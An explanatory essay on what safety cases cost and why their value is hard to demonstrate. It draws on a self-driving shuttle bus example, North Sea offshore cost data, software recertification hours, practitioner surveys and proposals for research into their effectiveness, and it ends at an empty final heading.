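# The cost of safety cases: why the effort is hard to justify, and whether agile methods and reuse reduce it

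## What is a safety case, and who has to be convinced by it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railway signalling, military aircraft, offshore oil platforms and self-driving vehicles, usually because a regulator or customer will not let the system run without one. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security or reliability.

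Writing a safety case takes skilled labour, somebody has to update it when the system changes, and most of its benefit is accidents that never happen. So people question whether it is worth the money. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins mention many anecdotal accounts of this complaint in *Safety Cases*. It is hard to answer, partly because people use "safety case" to mean quite different things.

*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online ASEMS safety guidance, defines a safety case as an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Kelly (2003) points out in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that absolute safety is unobtainable, so a safety case can show only that a system is safe enough against some agreed notion of tolerable risk. He also notes that almost anything, even a house-brick, is dangerous in the wrong setting,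 so the author has to define the context before arguing that the system is safe.

### A shuttle bus on a fixed route

Small self-driving shuttle buses are a good example because their makers restrict them heavily. In *Agile safety case for vehicle trial operations*, Myklebust, Stålhane and Wu (2022) describe buses that run at 12 to 30 km/h on predefined routes and, in many cases, still cannot steer around an obstacle. ISO 22737, the international standard for low-speed automated driving, covers vehicles below 32 km/h.

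One such bus might carry passengers between a railway station and a university campus, never exceeding 18 km/h, running only in daylight and never in snow, with a safety driver on board. Its safety case has to support the claim that the bus is acceptably safe on this route. In British practice, "acceptably" means that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. Roughly, the operator must have taken every precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

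Nobody can test a claim that broad directly. The author of the case breaks it into smaller claims until each one can rest on something a person could go and check:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The bus stays on its route and below 18 km/h | Route survey; tests of the speed limiter and of the geofence, a boundary in software that the bus must not cross |
| The bus detects people, cyclists and vehicles in its path and stops in time | Track tests with dummies; braking measurements; analysis of sensor faults |
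| The safety driver can always take over and bring the bus to a safe stop | Timed takeover trials; tests of the emergency stop; training records |
| The operating company runs the bus only in the conditions that the other claims assume | Operating manual; weather and maintenance logs; audits |

The last row is easy to forget. A manufacturer supplies a bus with rules for its use, such as "do not run in snow", and the bus's safety depends on someone following them. Myklebust and colleagues call these rules safety-related application conditions, and say each should be linked to at least one hazard and written so that the operator can understand it.

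The claim about stopping best shows the difference between evidence and argument. If track tests show that the bus reliably detects a child-sized dummy 20 metres ahead, that result is evidence, but an argument is needed to get from it to the claim that the bus will stop in time. At 18 km/h the bus covers 5 metres every second, so it travels 2 metres if 0.4 seconds pass before the brakes take effect. Braking steadily at 2.5 m/s², it then needs another v²/2a = 25/5 = 5 metres. The total stopping distance is 7 metres, well under the 20 available, so the bus stops in time.

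Having written that down, the author can see that the test did not cover a child who steps out from behind a parked van 4 metres ahead. The case now needs something more, such as a parking ban along that stretch, with evidence that someone enforces it, or a lower speed there, since the same calculation gives about 3.6 metres at 12 km/h.

Kelly reviewed a number of real safety cases and found that authors often neglect this step. They supply hundreds of pages of failure tables and fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard) without explaining how they bear on safety.

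Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, sort arguments into deterministic, probabilistic and qualitative. The stopping distance argument is deterministic because fixed rules give a yes or a no. A claim that the sensors miss fewer than one pedestrian in some large number of encounters would need a probabilistic argument, based on statistics. The argument about the safety driver is partly qualitative because it relies in part on training records, and good training bears only indirectly on what a driver does in the half-second that matters. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic arguments to qualitative ones, other things being equal.

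Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes such arguments as inductive, meaning that the premises strongly suggest the conclusion but do not guarantee it. Rushby would like any doubt to be confined to the evidence, so that if the sub-claims are true, the top claim must also be true. The shuttle case does not meet this standard, because its four rows do not cover a battery fire or a door that closes on a passenger.

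### How GSN draws it

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such an argument so that gaps of this kind are easier to see. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its rules. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains the standard.

Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles. The top one is "The bus is acceptably safe on this route". A solid-headed arrow runs down from it to a parallelogram containing the strategy, which describes how the argument proceeds. Here the strategy is "argue over each way the bus could hurt someone". More solid-headed arrows lead from the strategy to rectangles containing the four sub-claims, and from those to circles that each refer to an item of evidence, such as the braking report. Hollow-headed arrows attach the context, which for the shuttle is the route,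 the speed limit, the weather and the meaning of "acceptably safe".

An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, which the author states without support. For the shuttle, the obvious assumption is that the hazard analysis found every credible hazard. An oval marked "J" holds a justification for a choice the author made. If the author adds a claim about battery fires but has no support for it yet, a small hollow diamond at the bottom of its rectangle marks it as undeveloped. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

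The diagram makes an argument easier to attack, and that is most of its value. It does nothing to make the argument true, a point SCSC makes explicitly. An author can draw a bad argument in perfectly correct GSN. (There is a rival notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence or CAE, from the London consultancy Adelard. By Rushby's account it differs mainly in putting more weight on the written justification for each step and less on the overall shape.)

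### Safety work, reports and certificates

The braking tests, the hazard analysis and the driver training are safety work, and a responsible company would do most of it even without a safety case. The safety case draws on the results and explains why they are enough. In practice the border between the two is blurry, and Habli and colleagues doubt that a firm one exists. For example, a simulation that engineers run to explore a hazard could be part of the safety case or an input to it. An estimate of the safety case's cost will be far larger if it includes the braking tests than if it includes only the writing.

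The safety case report is a document that summarises the safety case at some point in the project. Typical headings include scope, system description, hazards, risk assessment and conclusions, and an author can fill in every one without connecting the evidence to the claim. Kelly warns that a company may have a document called the Safety Case but no safety case. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), however, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, applies the term to the whole body of safety documentation, though it too expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

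A certificate of compliance attests that a product or process meets the requirements of a standard. It is based on proof of compliance, meaning records showing that the developer carried out the steps the standard requires. According to Myklebust and colleagues, some parts of a shuttle bus may come with such a certificate but no safety case. They give the example of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The certificate is useful evidence, but whoever certified the brake controller knew nothing about this particular bus, its load or the hills on its route. Bishop and colleagues argue that nobody can call a component safe in isolation, and that its maker can show at most that it "does what it says on the tin".

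### Who writes it and who reads it

The developer designs and builds the system, and the operator runs it. The safety-case author, typically a safety engineer working for one of them, assembles the argument. An assessor, independent of the author, judges whether the argument and evidence are adequate. A regulator has the legal power to grant or refuse permission, and sometimes does the assessing too.

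Who has to produce the safety case depends on the industry. For trials of self-driving buses, it is normally the operator, who relies on whatever cases and certificates the manufacturer supplies for the vehicle and its parts. For the most capable AI systems, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, assign the job to the developer, whose case then goes to a reviewer and finally to a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator. They presume that the system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

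ONR, itself a regulator, puts the company that runs the plant first among those a safety case has to convince. It says the main purpose of a safety case is to give that company the information it needs to manage the plant safely. For the shuttle, the equivalent reader would be the depot manager who decides whether the bus goes out on a sleety morning. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) also lists members of the public among the people with a stake in a case, and Myklebust and colleagues belong to a project that set out to write a separate safety case for the public.

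Rushby worries that hardly any of these people will read the safety case. A one-off case may get scrutiny only from its developers and the certifying body, and that may be too little to overcome confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes.

### Prescribed steps or an argument

The older way to regulate safety is to tell people what to do. In 1852 the United States required steamboat owners to pressure-test their boilers and fit a safety valve. Under rules like these, the shuttle's manufacturer would install a specified kind of emergency stop, run a specified braking test, and then be free to sell the bus.

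This approach can work very well. According to Rushby, British boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade to 1875 to 317 in the decade to 1895, and deaths fell from 636 to 185, even though boilers were running at higher pressures by then. An 1899 assessment credited better design, operation and technology, so only part of the improvement can be attributed to the law. Airliner software still follows a broadly similar approach. Its governing guidelines, DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical software, and as of 2015 Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that had been traced to software failing to meet its requirements.

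Such rules are based on past experience, so they suit technologies that change slowly. A committee with no experience of self-driving buses cannot list the tests for them. The rules also usually come without reasons. DO-178C lets developers use alternative methods if they can explain why those methods are good enough, but this is awkward to do because the standard gives no explicit rationale for its own methods.

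Under argument-based regulation, the regulator instead sets a goal, and the company that creates the risk has to choose the evidence and defend that choice. This gives the company freedom, but it also has to do the thinking that a standards committee would otherwise have done once for the whole industry, and that work is a real part of a safety case's cost.

Most regimes mix the two. The shuttle's operator would run the performance tests in ISO 22737 and cite the results as evidence for the claim about stopping, then argue separately about the parked van.

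### Where the idea came from

Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases in the 1950s, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, and legislation made them compulsory there in 1965. The early nuclear cases were narratives, which became hard to follow as designs grew more complex. In the late 1970s, British engineers considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers could not find a good way to fit the computers into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument. The inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people, spread safety cases to the offshore industry, though Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, dates the concept itself to that inquiry. Rail and defence took up safety cases too, and in 1997 a Ministry of Defence standard became the first to explicitly require one for software, according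 to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a retrospective from Adelard. Most of the present method dates from the 1990s, when Adelard developed claims, arguments and evidence, and the University of York produced GSN and patterns, reusable argument structures with blanks to fill in. Cost was already a motive, and in the mid-1990s Wilson, Kelly and McDermid complained in *Safety Case Development* that safety cases were becoming "increasingly costly to produce". Since 2024, developers of frontier AI have also taken an interest.

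### Software that changes every few weeks

Those methods developed around systems that engineers designed once and rarely changed. Much software is now built using Scrum, which organises development into sprints, fixed periods of usually two to four weeks. The team keeps a backlog, an ordered list of everything it still has to build or fix. At the start of each sprint it takes items from the top, and by the end it has a tested piece of the system to show. Then it reorders the list and starts again.

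One sprint might improve how the shuttle bus recognises cyclists. The old track tests then no longer describe the bus on the road, so somebody has to do a change impact analysis to work out which requirements, tests, claims and evidence the change affects. In 1998, Bishop and Bloomfield warned against treating the safety case as a "bolt-on" that engineers write after they have built the system, because fitting one retrospectively is slow and expensive. With a new version of the bus every three weeks, engineers may never have a finished system to write the safety case for.

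## What does a safety case cost, and where does the effort go?

Most published figures for the cost of a safety case measure something broader, such as the cost of all the documents on a project or all the safety spending that followed a new law. The work on the case itself consists of writing the argument, gathering the evidence, getting both through independent review, and redoing some of this work each time the system changes.

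For each of these, it matters whether the company would have spent the money anyway, as it would have on the shuttle bus's braking tests. The parked van is harder to classify because the engineer noticed the problem only by writing the argument. The operator now has to pay someone to enforce a parking ban, and that expense could count as a cost of the safety case or as a cost of safe operation that the operator had so far been avoiding.

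### What the offshore oil industry paid

The best figures come from the North Sea. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain required every offshore installation to have a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. HSE commissioned researchers at Aberdeen University to find out what this cost, and the results appear in HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Nineteen companies reported their spending, counting only what went beyond normal operations:

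| Extra spending, 1992–95 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Preparing safety cases for existing installations | 102.1 |
| Preparing safety cases for new installations | 26.3 |
| Revising safety cases after modifications and the like | 6.0 |
| Changes to the installations themselves | 779.6 |
| Internal costs, such as safety management and training | 56.7 |
| Other | 0.3 |
| Total | 971.0 |

The first three rows come to about 14% of the total. Changes to the installations accounted for 80%, including £202 million for temporary refuges, where the crew can shelter from fire and gas, and £121 million for moving or separating living quarters. Oil & Gas Journal's *UK safety rules to carry big price tag* had predicted this pattern and called the cost of preparing the cases "comparatively minor".

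The researchers extrapolated their results to the whole industry and estimated that the regulations led to spending of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion in 1995 prices. Most of that money went on physical safety measures such as refuges, valves and gas detectors, so the total overstates the cost of the safety cases themselves.

The 14% includes gathering evidence as well as writing. Companies counted quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how likely a fire or explosion is and how many people it would kill, as part of preparing a case, and most of them hired contractors to do it. Some managers found the results useful for other purposes, such as planning maintenance. The argument alone must therefore have cost less than 14%, but the survey doesn't show how much less.

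However, the figures leave out a lot of senior people's time. Only six of the oil companies included it, and the researchers thought the missing time might have cost about £100 million. Many companies also said it was very hard to separate spending on the regulations from what they would have spent after Piper Alpha anyway.

Preparing the cases still cost an average of about £1.8 million per company per year, which helps explain why a high proportion of managers complained about paperwork. One objected to producing a separate safety case for each installation when some had identical designs.

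Revisions cost only £6 million because most of these cases were new. In 1995, revisions made up £3.6 million of the £24 million spent on preparation, and the first round of three-yearly resubmissions was still to come.

Rail, defence and aviation have plenty of experience with safety cases too, but comparable breakdowns for them are hard to find.

### Half of a software project?

For software, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues report in *Scrum, documentation and the IEC 61508-3:2010 software standard* that document work has in some cases taken up to 50% of all project resources. They take the figure from a 2010 conference paper by Wien and others. Wien, who works for the engineering company ABB, also co-wrote the Scrum paper.

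The figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show what a typical project spends. It also covers writing, maintaining and administering documents of every kind. IEC 61508 lists 31 documents for software alone, including test specifications, a list of the source code and a user manual, and a company would produce many of these for any serious product. So a project could spend half its resources on documents and very little of that on a safety case.

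Myklebust and colleagues say that, in their experience, a large part of this documentation serves only as proof of compliance, for certification or in case the product ends up in court. But the standard requires this documentation, so a company seeking certification would have to produce it even if it never wrote a safety case.

Another figure has a similar problem. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with stricter demands at each level. *The Cost of Quality* (Ganssle, 2012) summarises a model by Benediktsson, which estimates that SIL 3 software takes about 1.7 times the effort of ordinary software. That 70% increase is the extra effort of developing the software carefully, not the cost of a safety case. It also depends heavily on how good the company already is at developing software. In the same model, a company with very disciplined development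 can build SIL 3 software with no more effort than an undisciplined one spends on ordinary software.

### Gathering the evidence

In a small Japanese study, *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, Kuramitsu (2015) looks separately at the parts of the work on an assurance case. The case was for ASPEN, a website where students write and submit programming exercises, which was not safety-critical. Kuramitsu owned the system, one firm developed it, another ran it, and an instructor from a different institution represented the users. All four could challenge each other's claims.

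The method was quick to learn, and everyone could join in after a lecture of about an hour on GSN. Over 40 revisions, the case grew from 4 GSN elements to 134. Ready-made patterns helped people lay out most of the argument.

Collecting evidence was the hardest and most expensive part. The developers had run many tests of whether ASPEN's features worked, but these were little use for supporting the case's claims about availability and data loss. Neither the developers nor the operator wanted to spend extra on new evidence. The operator often asked the developers for more than they could provide, and Kuramitsu had to settle the argument.

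One gap in the evidence led to the service crashing in the middle of a class. The operator claimed that the servers could "scale out", meaning that extra machines would take up extra traffic, but never tested this with real traffic, and nobody objected. The case was written for students working at home, so it assumed at most five simultaneous users, but the class had 40. The operator took three weeks to find the cause. A load test beforehand would have been worth the money, though it would count as an extra cost of the assurance case only if the operator wouldn't have run one otherwise.

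"Most expensive" is a judgement, because Kuramitsu counted revisions and diagram elements rather than hours, and studied only one project, run by people who were new to assurance cases. Myklebust and colleagues make a compatible judgement about safety-critical software. They say that testing adds more effort than any other task, compared with a normal project. Developers have to test each unit, each function and the whole system, both in normal use and when errors occur, and be able to trace every test back to a requirement. Here too, only part of the extra effort makes the software safer, and the rest just completes the records.

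### Paying for the review

Independent review is easier to price, at least offshore, because HSE charges operators for assessing their safety cases. HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024) gives examples of these assessments, including one that took 133 hours for a new gas installation that normally has nobody on board and one that took 281 hours for a new deep-water drilling unit with about 90 people. The longest example took 629 hours.

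These hours are extra work, since without a safety case there would be nothing to assess, but they cover only the regulator's side. When HSE has a serious concern about a case, it sends the company a written note that the company has to deal with. According to the interim evaluation, by the end of March 1995 HSE had sent 13 notes about problems that companies had to resolve before it would accept their cases, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. About 45% of a sample of notes concerned engineering and another 40% concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment, so companies often had to do more analysis or install new equipment, rather than just reword the case.

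### What each change costs

In 2015 Britain introduced new offshore rules that required operators to revise their existing safety cases. HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* puts the one-off cost at about £140,000 for each installation producing oil or gas, with a range of £57,000 to £220,000. Roughly £30,000 of this went on adding information to the safety case and reviewing the full document.

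The largest item was £45,000 to extend the scheme under which an independent verifier checks critical equipment. Telling staff about the changes cost £23,000, nearly as much as revising the case. The regulator's assessment added about £8,100 on average, though for a few cases it cost several tens of thousands.

People struggled to say what they had spent, even when they were given a definition. At a workshop, industry representatives first thought £30,000 was too low, then agreed with it once HSE reminded them what it covered. One of the largest companies had included work unrelated to the new rules, so HSE excluded its answer. These problems arose when a regulator asked a narrow question about a recent expense, so a manager's offhand estimate of what "the safety case" cost may also be unreliable.

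Software changes constantly, while an oil platform gets a new set of rules every decade or so. In the slides for their paper, Myklebust and colleagues give minimum hours for the documents that a developer has to write afresh when recertifying a changed product under IEC 61508. The safety validation and the change impact analysis each take more than 40 hours, and the change request and the change log each take more than one. Any new development tools add at least 30 hours.

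Without new tools, that comes to at least 40 + 40 + 1 + 1 = 82 hours. A company that released a new version every month and repeated all of this each time would spend at least 12 × 82 = 984 hours a year, more than half of one person's working year. If it released after every two-week sprint, the total would be 26 × 82 = 2,132 hours, more than one full-time person's work.

These totals depend on the 82-hour figure, which is a sum of round minimums, not a measurement from a project. They also assume that the company recertifies every release. If customers could wait for improvements, it could save up its changes and recertify twice a year, for 164 hours. It seems most telling that even a one-line fix requires at least 82 hours, which may be reasonable for a redesigned braking function but is a lot for such a small change.

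The hours are also a poor measure of the effort a safety case adds. None of these documents is a safety case, so the hours exclude any time spent revising claims and arguments. They do include validation, which means checking that the software meets its safety requirements, and a responsible team would do much of that anyway. It would also do part of the impact analysis, since an engineer who changes the brake software needs to know what else the change might break.

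Engineers do a lot of this impact analysis by hand. *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2014) is based on 97 usable responses from practitioners in 28 countries and 16 industries, with aerospace the largest group. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, so the sample is not random. Of the 73 respondents who said how they trace the consequences of a change to a safety case, 41 did it entirely by hand, by reading documents and asking colleagues. Only two had tools that did most or all of the job. The tools respondents named most often were built by their own companies, followed by Word.

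In the survey, 90 people rated how often they ran into various difficulties, though it did not ask how many hours they spent. Half of them lacked adequate tools in most or all of their projects, and 42 had trouble just as often estimating how much effort a change would take. Of the 90, 37 regularly had a vast number of items to trace. More experienced people reported these problems almost as often as beginners did. A company that can't predict the effort of a change will also find it hard to budget for upkeep.

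Of 73 respondents, 21 said that changes to the evidence never affected the safety case, or did so in only a few projects. De la Vara and colleagues suspect that some companies are failing to update their safety cases, but note that an item may change before the safety case refers to it, or the change may not matter to the argument. The comparison with design specifications is only mildly worrying. Their figure was nearly the same, 20 of 76, but one would expect changes to affect a safety case more often, because it depends on all the other evidence.

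### What 17 companies said

Stålhane and Myklebust (2023), in *The many faces of safety cases*, asked companies directly how they go about this work. They held group interviews over Microsoft Teams with 35 experts from 17 companies and organisations, 13 of them in Norway and Sweden and the rest in Denmark, Turkey, Britain and the United States. These are the main counts:

| What the company said | Companies, of 17 |
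|---|---|
| Work on the safety case should start as early as possible | 13 |
| A safety case improves communication | 13 |
| The safety case should come before the safety plan | 11 |
| The reason for making a safety case is to show compliance | 10 |
| It keeps links between the product and its safety case | 8 |
| Mentioned reuse or patterns | 6 |
| A good safety case is time-consuming to write | 5 |
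| It builds the safety case continuously during development | 3 |

(The paper also prints percentages, but it gives ten out of 17 as 56%, when it is 59%, so the counts are safer.)

These were open discussions, so the counts often show only who brought a subject up. That may be why only five companies mentioned the effort, which seems low given how often people complain about it. The other 12 may think safety cases are quick to write, or they may have found the point too obvious to mention.

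The choice of interviewees also matters. They were assessors, safety-case authors, risk experts and staff of safety authorities, and about half had held more than one of these roles. As Stålhane and Myklebust point out, none was a software developer or mechanical engineer working on a product. People who write safety cases for a living are perhaps unlikely to describe them as a distraction. However, Stålhane and Myklebust do report that people often see the safety case as bureaucracy that takes effort away from "real engineering work". None of the companies built AI systems, so we can't tell from the interviews whether AI developers face similar costs.

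The table suggests where effort is wasted. Thirteen companies wanted an early start, but only three kept building the case throughout development. When a company leaves the case until later, the safety department has to collect information that other people on the project already have. Stålhane and Myklebust wonder whether those people should write the case instead.

The order of the documents matters for similar reasons. Eleven companies wanted to write the safety case first, because its claims show what evidence the safety plan has to provide for. Engineers can then collect that evidence during testing they would do anyway. Five preferred to write the plan first and use the case later to show that they had met each requirement. If a claim then needs a test that nobody planned, somebody has to go back and run it.

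Some safety cases also contain unnecessary material, which someone has to write and an assessor has to read. Stålhane and Myklebust say that people sometimes use the safety case as a "garbage can" for anything that might be a concern, relevant or not, to be on the safe side.

Only eight companies said they kept a record of which parts of the product relate to which parts of the safety case. Without that record, an engineer who changes the shuttle's cyclist detection has no quick way to find the claims that depend on it. Either someone rereads the whole case, which is slow, or the company leaves it unchanged and it gradually stops matching the shuttle. Stålhane and Myklebust conclude that companies often leave the safety case out of change impact analysis, which lowers the cost of upkeep only by letting the case become inaccurate.

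All ten companies that gave a reason for making safety cases said they did it to show that they had followed the relevant standards and regulations. One company said that a safety case proves nothing and only describes how the developers worked.

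## Why is the effort hard to justify?

A manager knows what a safety case costs, but nobody can point to an accident that it prevented. If the shuttle bus runs for five years without hitting anyone, nobody can tell from the accident record whether the parking ban that came out of its safety case saved a child's life or whether no child would ever have stepped out at that spot.

Regulators mostly require safety cases where accidents are severe and infrequent. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) points out that this makes it difficult to get statistically meaningful data on what the cases achieve, whereas accident rates could be compared across a large enough number of buses, for example. A single company could run an experiment by building the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without, but Habli and colleagues think senior managers are unlikely to approve this because assuring a system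 once is already expensive. Even if they did, the company probably wouldn't learn much, because the most likely result is that neither system would have an accident.

### How many accidents would it have to prevent?

Suppose a safety case costs 500,000, in any currency, and has some chance p of preventing an accident that would cost 100 million. It breaks even when

p × 100,000,000 = 500,000, so p = 0.005, or 0.5%.

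A company that wrote such cases routinely would get its money back if more than one in 200 of them prevented an accident on that scale.

It is very hard to find out whether safety cases meet even this seemingly low threshold. To show with about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.5%, a sceptic would need about 600 comparable, independent projects in which the safety case never prevented such a loss. If the rate were exactly 0.5%, the chance of seeing no successes in n projects would be 0.995ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n reaches 600. This is an example of the "rule of three": after n trials without a success, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The survey of offshore costs after Piper Alpha covered only 19 companies.

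Even 600 is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody can recognise a success. In practice, researchers can count only the accidents that do happen, so they would have to compare projects that had safety cases with projects that didn't. Say that 1% of projects without a safety case suffer the accident, and that a safety case halves this to 0.5%, which is just enough to break even. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of projects needed in each group is roughly

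(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 4,700.

That is more than 9,000 projects in total, all similar enough to compare.

The break-even figure is also too simple. It leaves out smaller benefits, such as catching a design fault before it becomes expensive to fix, which would lower the figure. It also leaves out the cost of acting on the safety case's findings. If the company spends 5 million on modifications because of the case, the total bill is 5.5 million, and the case and modifications together have to prevent the accident in 5.5% of projects to break even. This matters a lot offshore, where most of the spending went on physical changes. Finally, the calculation assumes that a safety case can't do any harm. Leveson disputes this because she worries about confirmation bias.

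The most serious omission is what else the money could buy. If spending the same 500,000 on better sensors would prevent the accident in 2% of projects, a safety case that prevents it in 1% is the worse choice, even though its expected savings are twice its cost.

### Who pays and who benefits

The calculation includes the whole loss of 100 million, no matter who bears it. Suppose that only 20 million would fall on the company, and the rest on injured passengers, their families, insurers and public services. The company's own break-even point is then 500,000 / 20,000,000 = 2.5%. A safety case that prevents the accident in 1% of projects saves society an average of 1 million per project, twice its cost. It saves the company only 200,000, so a company that considered only its own finances would not write it.

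This gives a regulator a reason to make safety cases compulsory. Once they are compulsory, however, a company pays for one mainly to get permission to operate, and that permission is worth the same whether or not the case makes anyone safer. Companies' spending on safety cases is therefore weak evidence that the cases prevent accidents.

The costs and benefits also fall on different people within a company. A project manager pays for the shuttle's safety case out of this year's budget, while the accident it prevents might have happened years later under someone else. That is probably why the project manager is often the one complaining.

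Better data wouldn't entirely settle whether the effort is justified. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway say that decisions about whether a safety improvement is worth its cost are "unavoidably political". They add that a study has to measure how much better one method is than another, because knowing only which is better isn't enough to decide whether to pay extra for it.

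### What the York researchers want to know

Habli and colleagues warn that their own field risks a "crisis of legitimacy" unless it can produce trustworthy evidence that safety cases are effective and worth the cost. They work at the University of York, where much of the safety case method comes from.

By net value for safety, they mean that money and effort spent on a safety case do more good than they would if spent on other safety work. They found little serious research on this. They regard reports of big projects that succeeded with safety cases, such as one they cite on the Channel Tunnel, as little more than detailed anecdotes. Comparing projects is also very difficult because the systems, and the ways people report on them, differ so much.

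They don't conclude that safety cases are useless. Nobody has shown that most other safety activities are worth the money either, and the research is slow, expensive and has few public examples to draw on. So they would rather ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and if so, where, when and how.

They also reject the usual starting assumption of an experiment, that the treatment has no effect. A safety case certainly has an effect, because it costs money, and the money probably comes out of some other safety activity. If the shuttle's operator paid for its safety case by cutting the track tests, the shuttle could end up less safe. Researchers should therefore also test whether safety cases make things worse.

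The main earlier work on the question is a report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. It draws on published literature, little of it systematic, and on interviews in which people described their own work. Habli and colleagues list seven claims that Rinehart and colleagues extracted about assurance cases:

1. They succeed where they are suitable.
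2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
4. They organise information more effectively.
5. They deal with the problems of modern certification.
6. They are an efficient route to certification compared with other approaches.
7. They are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

None of these is an explicit claim that systems with assurance cases have fewer accidents. The first is nearly impossible to refute, because a supporter can always say that the method didn't suit a project that failed. The sixth comes closest to a claim about cost, but an efficient route to certification doesn't necessarily make the system safer. The seventh describes a benefit to the company, which may have to defend itself in court.

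Habli and colleagues consider these claims too broad to study easily. In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, Graydon (2020) derived narrower ones from them, using a template with four blanks: a given *form of argument* produces more or better *value* of some kind for a given *actor* than some *alternative*. For the shuttle, the hypothesis might be that a GSN diagram helps an assessor find more missing evidence than a written report does. Researchers could test this at fairly low cost by removing the same pieces of evidence from both versions and giving each to a different group of assessors. Naming the actor is also useful because something that saves the assessor time may take up a great deal of the author's.

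Habli and colleagues like the hypotheses but think there are too many small ones that don't fit together. They also object that the form has no place to specify the type of system or the setting. For example, a diagram might help with a novel self-driving bus but be a waste of time for a conventional one.

Habli and colleagues also want an explanation of how safety cases change what people do, with rival explanations to test against it. For example, writing the argument might make engineers notice gaps and then change the design. Alternatively, the safety department might write the case on its own, and the engineers might never look at it. These explanations lead to different predictions, which a researcher could check within months by sitting in on design meetings, without waiting for an accident. Habli and colleagues suggest that such research might find, for example, that a case helps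 only when the people writing it expect the regulator to review it rigorously.

The answer would also affect how to cut costs. In a talk, Bloomfield (2025) distinguished between people who produce good assurance cases because they struggle and people who produce them despite struggling. Software that writes the case for engineers would save money without losing anything if the struggle is just a nuisance, but it would remove much of the benefit if the struggle is what makes them understand the system.

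### Would prescriptive standards be a better buy?

Habli and colleagues mention a credible alternative, spending the money on detailed standards for particular kinds of product. The slides *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons* compare software with older branches of engineering, where standards specify which properties engineers must determine and sometimes exactly how to analyse them. Software standards, by contrast, are generic, concentrate on the development process and contain almost nothing about the product. On this view, the remedy is better standards, though the slides also describe safety cases as having a significant focus on the product.

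An industry could save a lot of money by sharing one set of rules instead of having each operator write its own safety case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a standard for shuttle buses costs 5 million to write, and each operator then spends 200,000 following it instead of 500,000 on a safety case. Each operator saves 300,000, so the savings exceed the cost of writing the standard once 17 operators use it. With 100 operators, the industry spends 25 million instead of 50 million. But one standard can replace the separate safety cases only if the buses and routes are similar enough, and if following it makes the buses just as safe.

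The evidence that prescriptive standards make systems safe is also poor. Graydon and Holloway don't think the good record of airliner software shows that DO-178C made it safe, because careful developers might be more likely both to follow the standard and to build safe software. At a workshop they organised in 2014, several participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

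According to Graydon and Holloway, nobody has properly measured whether following a standard correlates with having fewer accidents. Many of the accidents are too rare to show a correlation, the standards have gone through several versions, and some assessors seem more lenient than others. Companies hold much of the relevant data and may not want to release it, in case competitors copy them or someone sues. All these problems also apply to safety cases, so a sceptic who rejects safety cases for lack of evidence can't consistently recommend DO-178C on its record alone.

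The two approaches also check different things. DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements and leaves other standards to cover whether those requirements are safe. The shuttle's software could reliably meet a requirement to detect a child 20 metres away, and the child behind the parked van would still be in danger. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that faulty requirements are a bigger problem than faulty code. This is a reason to spend money on safety analysis, although a safety case isn't the only way to do it.

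Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would compare the approaches directly. Engineers would assure aircraft software using one or more of a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log showing that every risk is low or tolerable, and the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess the engineers' understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

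The sketch includes two examples, the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner and software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. One plausible hypothesis is that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference to the brakes, which are familiar, but would reduce safety events for the taxiing software. Too much rigour might backfire even for the taxiing software, because formal mathematical notation makes the argument harder to discuss.

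If that is right, it makes sense to follow a standard for familiar technology and save safety cases for new technology. But the study has only been proposed. Habli and colleagues admit that it would be expensive and aren't sure that industry would pay for it. If one company paid, its competitors would get the answer for free. The events in the five-year count are also rare, so the measurements of what engineers understood would probably be more informative.

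### What practitioners report

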